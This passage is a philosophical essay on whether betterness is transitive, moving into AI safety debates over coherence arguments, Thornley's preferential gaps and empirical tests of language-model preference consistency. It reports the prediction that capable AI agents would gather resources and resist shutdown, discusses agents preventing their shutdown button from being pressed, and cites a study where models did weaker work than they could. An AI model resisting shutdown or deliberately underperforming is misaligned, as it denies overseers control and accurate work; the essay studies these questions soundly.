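Temkin answers that transitivity then "fails to apply". He says it mattered because it let us find the best option by comparing pairs, with each option staying the same whatever else was available. Voorhoeve replies that transitivity does apply. For example, it implies that saving the 10,000 is better than saving the billions when the billions' claims don't count. We can also still find the best option by comparing pairs if we first check which claims count given everything we could do.

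Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, gets a similar result without changing the descriptions. He holds the set of available options fixed and asks whether betterness is transitive within that set. Temkin's examples don't show that transitivity fails there, because each ranking in them comes from a different set. Temkin wants a stronger principle that carries rankings over from one set to another. But Handfield points out that by this standard "better than" might not even be asymmetric. In Parfit's example, world A might be better than world B when they are the only options, and world B better than world A when A+ is also possible. Temkin insists that "better than" is asymmetric. He could mean asymmetric within a context, but then it is hard to see why he shouldn't treat transitivity the same way.

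Much of this dispute is about which principle deserves the name "transitivity", but describing outcomes more finely also helps more in some cases than in others. In the rescue case, one can care about whether a person's claim counts against someone else's life. It is harder to find a comparable difference in a choice about one's own pain, because sixteen bites a month feel the same whether the alternative was torture or B. If a rational person must be indifferent between those two descriptions, Gustafsson's test treats them as one outcome, and the preferences remain cyclic.

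### Objections that don't need an exploiter

Voorhoeve's most basic objection applies even without trades. When options are ranked in a circle, each is worse than some other option, so a person who refuses to choose anything worse than an available alternative can't choose at all. If value judgments are supposed to guide choice, circular ones fail to do so.

The best reply is that pairwise judgments compare only two options at a time. Rabinowicz calls a circle of such judgments "benign" if at least one option in it is still worth choosing when all of them are available, and "vicious" if none is. In his example, a hundred options are compared on a hundred considerations. Each option loses to the next on ninety-nine of them, and the last loses to the first in the same way. Majority rule produces a circle, yet one might reasonably say that all hundred options are equally worth choosing.

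Temkin can use this reply because he holds that a third option can change how two others compare. But if he says that C is best when all three lives are available, the lives don't form a circle within that set, and his view is then close to Handfield's. This version of the reply doesn't work for the circles Muñoz describes, which come from fixed values, because adding a third option doesn't change any of the rankings.

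Huemer uses the standard pump to argue directly about value. Each trade seems rational given the three judgments, yet the result is clearly a mistake. He thinks the most plausible explanation is that at least one of the judgments is false. But the mistake could instead be in the step from judgment to action. Rabinowicz describes someone who has good evidence that they will soon be brainwashed into doubting a well-supported claim. A bookmaker can sell them a series of bets, some now and some later, that guarantees a loss, although there is nothing wrong with their present beliefs. Rabinowicz recognizes that the analogy is imperfect, because an agent with circular preferences doesn't expect their judgment to deteriorate. But the example does show that we can't infer a false belief from a sure loss alone.

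Huemer's other argument is harder to answer. It uses his series of a hundred pains, in which $E_1$ is a year of torture and each later pain is slightly milder and twice as long. According to the spectrum judgments, each pain is worse than the one before it, but $E_1$ is worse than $E_{100}$. The argument compares suffering all the odd-numbered pains with suffering all the even-numbered ones.

- Start with the odd pains and replace $E_1$ with $E_2$, $E_3$ with $E_4$, and so on up to $E_{99}$ with $E_{100}$. Every replacement is worse, so the even collection seems worse.
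- Start with the even pains and replace $E_{100}$ with $E_1$, $E_2$ with $E_3$, and so on up to $E_{98}$ with $E_{99}$. Every replacement is again worse, so the odd collection seems worse.

The two collections can't each be worse than the other. That would contradict asymmetry, which Temkin accepts, and no third option is involved. If we give up the claim that $E_1$ is worse than $E_{100}$, the second comparison fails and the even pains are simply worse.

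Temkin's best reply is to question the step from the parts to the whole. If we replace the pains one at a time, we get a chain of collections, each worse than the last, but comparing the first with the final one requires transitivity, which is the principle in dispute. If we replace them all at once, we need a separate principle, that making every part of a collection worse makes the whole worse. Dougherty needed a similar assumption about Jones's ice cream.

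One of Temkin's own cases gives him a reason to doubt Huemer's principle. Among 1,010 people, it seems better for each to suffer one day of pain than for one of them to suffer a thousand days. But suppose we face that choice a thousand times, with a different person at risk of the thousand days each time. If we always spread the pain, all 1,010 people suffer for a thousand days. If we never spread it, only 1,000 people do, so the choices that each seemed better lead to a worse total. A total utilitarian would reject the first judgment, since spreading adds ten days of pain each time. Anyone who accepts that judgment already has a reason to doubt Huemer's principle. Still, Temkin now has to give up a second very plausible principle in order to doubt the first.

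### Doubting the judgments instead

Some critics think the judgments that produce the circle are mistaken. Voorhoeve cites studies showing that when two options are similar in one respect, people concentrate on the other. Neighboring pains in the spectrum have similar intensities and very different durations, so people probably give duration too much weight. When they compare torture with mosquito bites, they focus mostly on the difference in intensity and probably give duration too little weight. People could then have circular preferences even if the value of the pains is transitive.

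Temkin asks whether Voorhoeve would really choose a pain of −596 for four years over a pain of −597 for two. Voorhoeve answers that if the pain falls by one unit and doubles in length at each step, the last pain will outlast the age of the universe. He thinks we can trust our judgments only about series that fit into something like a normal lifespan. Such a series needs larger steps, and people plausibly misjudge at least one of them. This makes the single-life spectrum weaker evidence against transitivity than it first appears, though it doesn't identify the mistaken judgment. Kagan (2015), in *The Costs of Transitivity*, agrees with Temkin that the beliefs conflict, but most of the examples leave him inclined to keep transitivity, except for a case involving infinity.

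Handfield offers a less drastic revision in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*. He imagines a subject who accepts most of the rankings in the spectrum but can't decide at two points, one of them between years of flu and years of migraine. Adding a small bonus to one option doesn't settle the choice, so the subject isn't indifferent. Handfield suggests that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. One such gap wouldn't be enough, because the other rankings, by transitivity, would imply a ranking there too. With two gaps, the circle of rankings breaks into two chains, and the subject can choose the best life in either chain and avoid the torture.

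The weakness in Handfield's account is that each step of a finely graded spectrum still looks like a clear worsening, and Handfield can't say where the gaps in comparability are. But Temkin can't say which three lives violate transitivity either, and many philosophers already accept that some values are incomparable. An agent who fits Handfield's account has incomplete preferences, however, and Gustafsson has a separate money pump for such agents.

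## Will capable AI agents be driven to maximize expected utility?

Some writers on AI safety use money-pump arguments to predict that capable AI systems will come to act as if they were maximizing expected utility. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this case in 2007 and 2008, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a widely cited version of it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

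Yudkowsky begins with a money pump about pizza toppings. If you pay to end up with the slice you started with, he calls that a dominated strategy, because keeping the slice for free would have been strictly better. He then extends the idea to quantities with the example of Robert, who runs a hospital and wants only to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. If Robert spends $1,000,000 on a transplant that saves one person and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more people by moving the money. To avoid such mistakes, he has to act as if he put one consistent price on a life, even if he never thinks of a number.

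The full argument has three steps.

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will pursue dominated strategies in some situations.
2. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable AI agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

People who accept that capable AI agents will be driven to maximize expected utility often expect these agents to gather resources and resist being shut down, since both would help with almost any goal.

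Step 2 is a prediction, so it needs different support from a claim about rationality. Gustafsson needs only a possible exploiter to argue that a preference is irrational. To predict that AI systems won't have that preference, we need some process that would remove it, such as training, competition between companies, or a system revising itself. If the preference never harms the system in the situations it meets, these processes may not remove it. The objection that hardly anyone meets a dean like the one in Gustafsson's example is therefore much stronger against this prediction than against Gustafsson's argument.

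### Are there any coherence theorems?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued against step 1 by checking the theorems its defenders usually cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links expected utility to the four axioms but isn't about losses. Savage's theorem is similar, except that it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting step 1, because it shows that an agent avoids dominated policies only by maximizing expected utility. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

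That leaves the money pumps for the separate axioms, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails. Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg and a dollar, and someone offers to swap them for its long-lost wedding album. The agent has no preference between the two options, and it still wouldn't have one if the dollar were taken away. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

A is the egg with the dollar, A− is the egg alone, and B is the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. The pump comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, and Gustafsson discusses it. The agent can first swap A for B, and then B for A−. Its preferences don't rule out either swap, so it might end up with the egg alone when it could have kept the dollar as well.

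But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps either. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A will then refuse A− and keep the album. By its own standards it loses nothing by refusing, because it doesn't prefer A− to the album. Thornley argues that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness and never makes the agent act against a preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the offers in advance, and that it can use backward induction.

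The policy conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability because it makes the agent's choice about the album depend on what it used to own. This conflict matters less for predicting how AI agents will behave than for judging whether they are rational, since a developer can give a system a record of its past choices, and training that penalizes losses could teach the system to use that record.

### What the critics said

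Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that Thornley was using an odd definition of "coherence theorem", since all theorems have conditions. He offered a theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between two states of the world, and no series of switches that ends where it began would cost it money overall. Then its preferences can't form a cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but said that it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes complete preferences, since an agent with a price for every switch already has them. By the end of the exchange, Shah and Thornley agreed on most of the substance, including that the case for completeness is weak.

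Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought that Thornley needed a more compelling argument against completeness. A further objection is that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, someone could build a similarly capable one with complete preferences. The agent with complete preferences would often be simpler and wouldn't need a special policy. This objection seems the most serious to me because it concerns which agents are likely to exist, but it doesn't show that training would favor the simpler design.

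Thornley wants agents to have preferential gaps because an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and he hopes that an agent with the right gaps would not. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that gaps would lead the agent into dominated strategies. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) answered with a formal version of Thornley's idea. The agent considers the plans acceptable to it now and picks one that none of the others previously dominated. Petersen proved that this rule protects the agent from sure losses, even under uncertainty, if it also uses backward induction.

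Petersen also considered whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, a worry known as trammelling. He argues that if the agent knows what choices it will face, it picks one acceptable plan and follows it. He compares it to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have picked the water. If the agent doesn't know what choices are coming, new options can fill in some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proved that there is a permanent limit on how many.

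A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning. I think the objection is right about the agent's observable behavior, which may look just like that of an agent with complete preferences once it has picked a plan. Petersen replies that the agent could have picked any of several plans. Whether that is enough for safety depends on which plans were acceptable at the start.

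### Thornley's escape and Temkin's circles

Thornley doubts completeness, while Temkin's cases give some reason to doubt transitivity. Temkin's examples are about the value of outcomes, so to compare the two doubts, we have to imagine an AI agent that acts on the judgments in his spectrum.

Handfield's subject, who can't rank flu against migraine, has gaps in their preferences but no cycle, so Thornley's policy can protect them. An agent that accepts all of Temkin's spectrum judgments does have a cycle. Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't assume completeness, so giving up completeness doesn't avoid it. Thornley's proof doesn't cover this agent, because it assumes transitive strict preferences. Petersen's result has a similar condition, which rules out any cycle of "at least as good as" that includes a strict preference.

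An agent with circular preferences that follows Thornley's policy in the Upfront Money Pump loses no money but ends up with the torture. Let A, B and C again be the life with torture, the life in between and the life with mosquito bites. The agent refuses to pay $1 to keep A. It then can't take B, which it likes less than A minus $1. Having turned down B, it can't take C, which it likes less than B. So it keeps A, even though at the last step it prefers C. An agent with gaps in its preferences can follow the policy without choosing against them, but for an agent with circular preferences the policy is a kind of resolute choice.

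Preferences can also be nontransitive without forming a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. One commenter proposed letting the agent choose between A and C and, if it took C, charging it a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. Thornley answered that an agent that looked ahead would see that choosing C leads to A minus two pennies, and would choose A at the start. So an AI agent with nontransitive preferences could avoid this loss, but it would have to be unable to compare the ends of the spectrum. Temkin thinks most people can compare them easily.

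### Does maximizing expected utility mean having goals?

Even if the argument worked, we might learn very little from its conclusion. Shah had argued earlier that any behavior maximizes some utility function. A robot that does nothing but twitch, for example, perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the complete history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. But this robot has no reason to gather resources or resist being switched off.

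This is the same problem as relabelling contract A each time the academic gets it back. To predict anything, we have to assume that the agent cares about a limited set of things. Yudkowsky's example assumes that Robert cares about the number of lives saved and not about whole histories. Shah accepts that there may be good reasons to expect AI systems to pursue goals, but he thinks coherence arguments don't provide them.

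Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the coherence argument still helps predict how AI systems will change. By "goal-directed" she means consistently doing whatever makes favored outcomes more likely. Suppose a system cares about money and lives but trades them at inconsistent rates. It could get more of both by making the rates consistent, so the system and its developers have a reason to do so. This pressure wouldn't affect the twitching robot, which has nothing to gain. But most developers are trying to build systems that get things done, so Grace's argument applies to the systems that matter most.

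The pressure to maximize expected utility depends on how much an agent loses by being inconsistent. The philosopher Adam Bales points out that maximizing has disadvantages too, so a system might do better by tolerating a weakness that others will rarely exploit. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He adds that people might be unable to spot a very powerful system's remaining mistakes, in which case it could still make sense for them to treat it as coherent.

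Training can also push systems towards complete preferences for reasons unrelated to exploitation. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that companies commonly train language models on people's choices between two answers. People have to pick one even if they find the answers incomparable. They may pick differently next time, which makes them look irrational to the system learning from them. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a safe AI assistant has to allow for incomplete preferences in the people it serves.

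### How consistent are the choices of language models?

Researchers have begun to test language models for cyclic preferences. They use "prefer" to describe a pattern of choices that needn't involve feelings or desires.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They estimated that the largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility just over 60% of the time.

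These results support the prediction that more capable systems will be more consistent, at least when they compare two options at a time. They are weaker evidence of completeness. Mazeika and colleagues took growing decisiveness as a sign of it, but a model with a preferential gap still has to answer "A" or "B" when those are the only replies allowed. To find a gap, a researcher has to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes.

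*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made the choices more realistic by having 20 models begin the task they picked. When the models chose which questions to answer, the more capable ones again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models strongly favored whichever option came first, or whichever came second, and this can create cycles. Leaving those models out weakened the correlation to −0.60 for the questions. For a set of professional tasks, it weakened to −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models.

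### When the options change slightly

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes, twenty times each. If a model is consistent, it should never choose an outcome less often when the outcome is made more attractive, which would be a reversal. When two versions of the same outcome were compared directly, the models picked the more attractive one about 97% of the time. But when the versions were compared with unrelated outcomes, on average only 59.5% of the seven-version series had no reversals.

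The table shows the percentage of series without a reversal for six of the models, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that consistency doesn't simply rise with capability, and that reasoning helps more than size. The first claim fits the table, since GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller Mini version in both settings. The second claim is based mainly on the GPT-5.4 family. Reasoning helped two of the other models only a little, and GLM-4.5-Hybrid did worse with it.

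The test also counts a fall from choosing an outcome 90% of the time to 85% as a reversal, although the model still clearly favors that outcome and no cycle results. But a model that ignored the differences between versions would get a perfect score. So the 59.5% can't be compared directly with the 1% rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*.

Adding an option can also change a model's choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, but adding a third, clearly worse investment could change how strongly a model favored one of the other two. Temkin also allows a third option to affect how two others compare, by changing which factors matter, but a clearly worse investment doesn't seem to do that.

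### What averages can hide

Researchers often average a model's answers over different wordings or orders. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven moral principles, six levels of severity, and both orders of presentation. Only 36 of the 60 resulting sets of choices were consistent with some ranking of the principles, though coin flips would produce a consistent ranking of seven items only about once in 400 tries. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 cases. After averaging, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking, but for three of those four it matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

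The models in this study answered without reasoning first, and they might do better with reasoning. Still, the result is a reason for caution about *Utility Engineering*, which also averages over the order of the options. If a model always picks the first option, averaging makes it look indifferent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that some models switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. In one test, they asked models which person a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that random noise around one ranking couldn't explain the inconsistencies in the seven models they tested, and that a mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better. A mixture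 can produce circular preferences in the same way majority rule did in Rabinowicz's example.

They interpret this as evidence that models have several different values. But they found similar inconsistencies when the models compared the populations of US cities, a question with a correct answer. Conflicting values can't explain those inconsistencies, so some of the ones in the moral cases may also be mistakes.

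### From single choices to behavior over time

A model may rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highest. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated the preferences of seven models, and the estimates predicted 94.4% of the choices that hadn't been used to make them. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, promising that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. When the model ranked that outcome highly, judges preferred its work only 51.2% of the time, close to chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%, so they could have done better work for the outcomes they preferred but didn't.

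None of these experiments offered a model a series of trades, so they can't show whether a money pump would work on it. A model whose choices form a cycle when it sees each pair separately might detect the money pump when all the offers appear in one conversation. A model with few cycles on average might still lose money to a seller who controls the order in which the options appear. Buchanan and Foster point out that the person the model was acting for would bear the loss.

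Memory would also matter, because Thornley's policy requires an agent to know what it has turned down. If a company assigned each trade to a separate copy of a model, with no record of earlier trades, the copies couldn't follow the policy.
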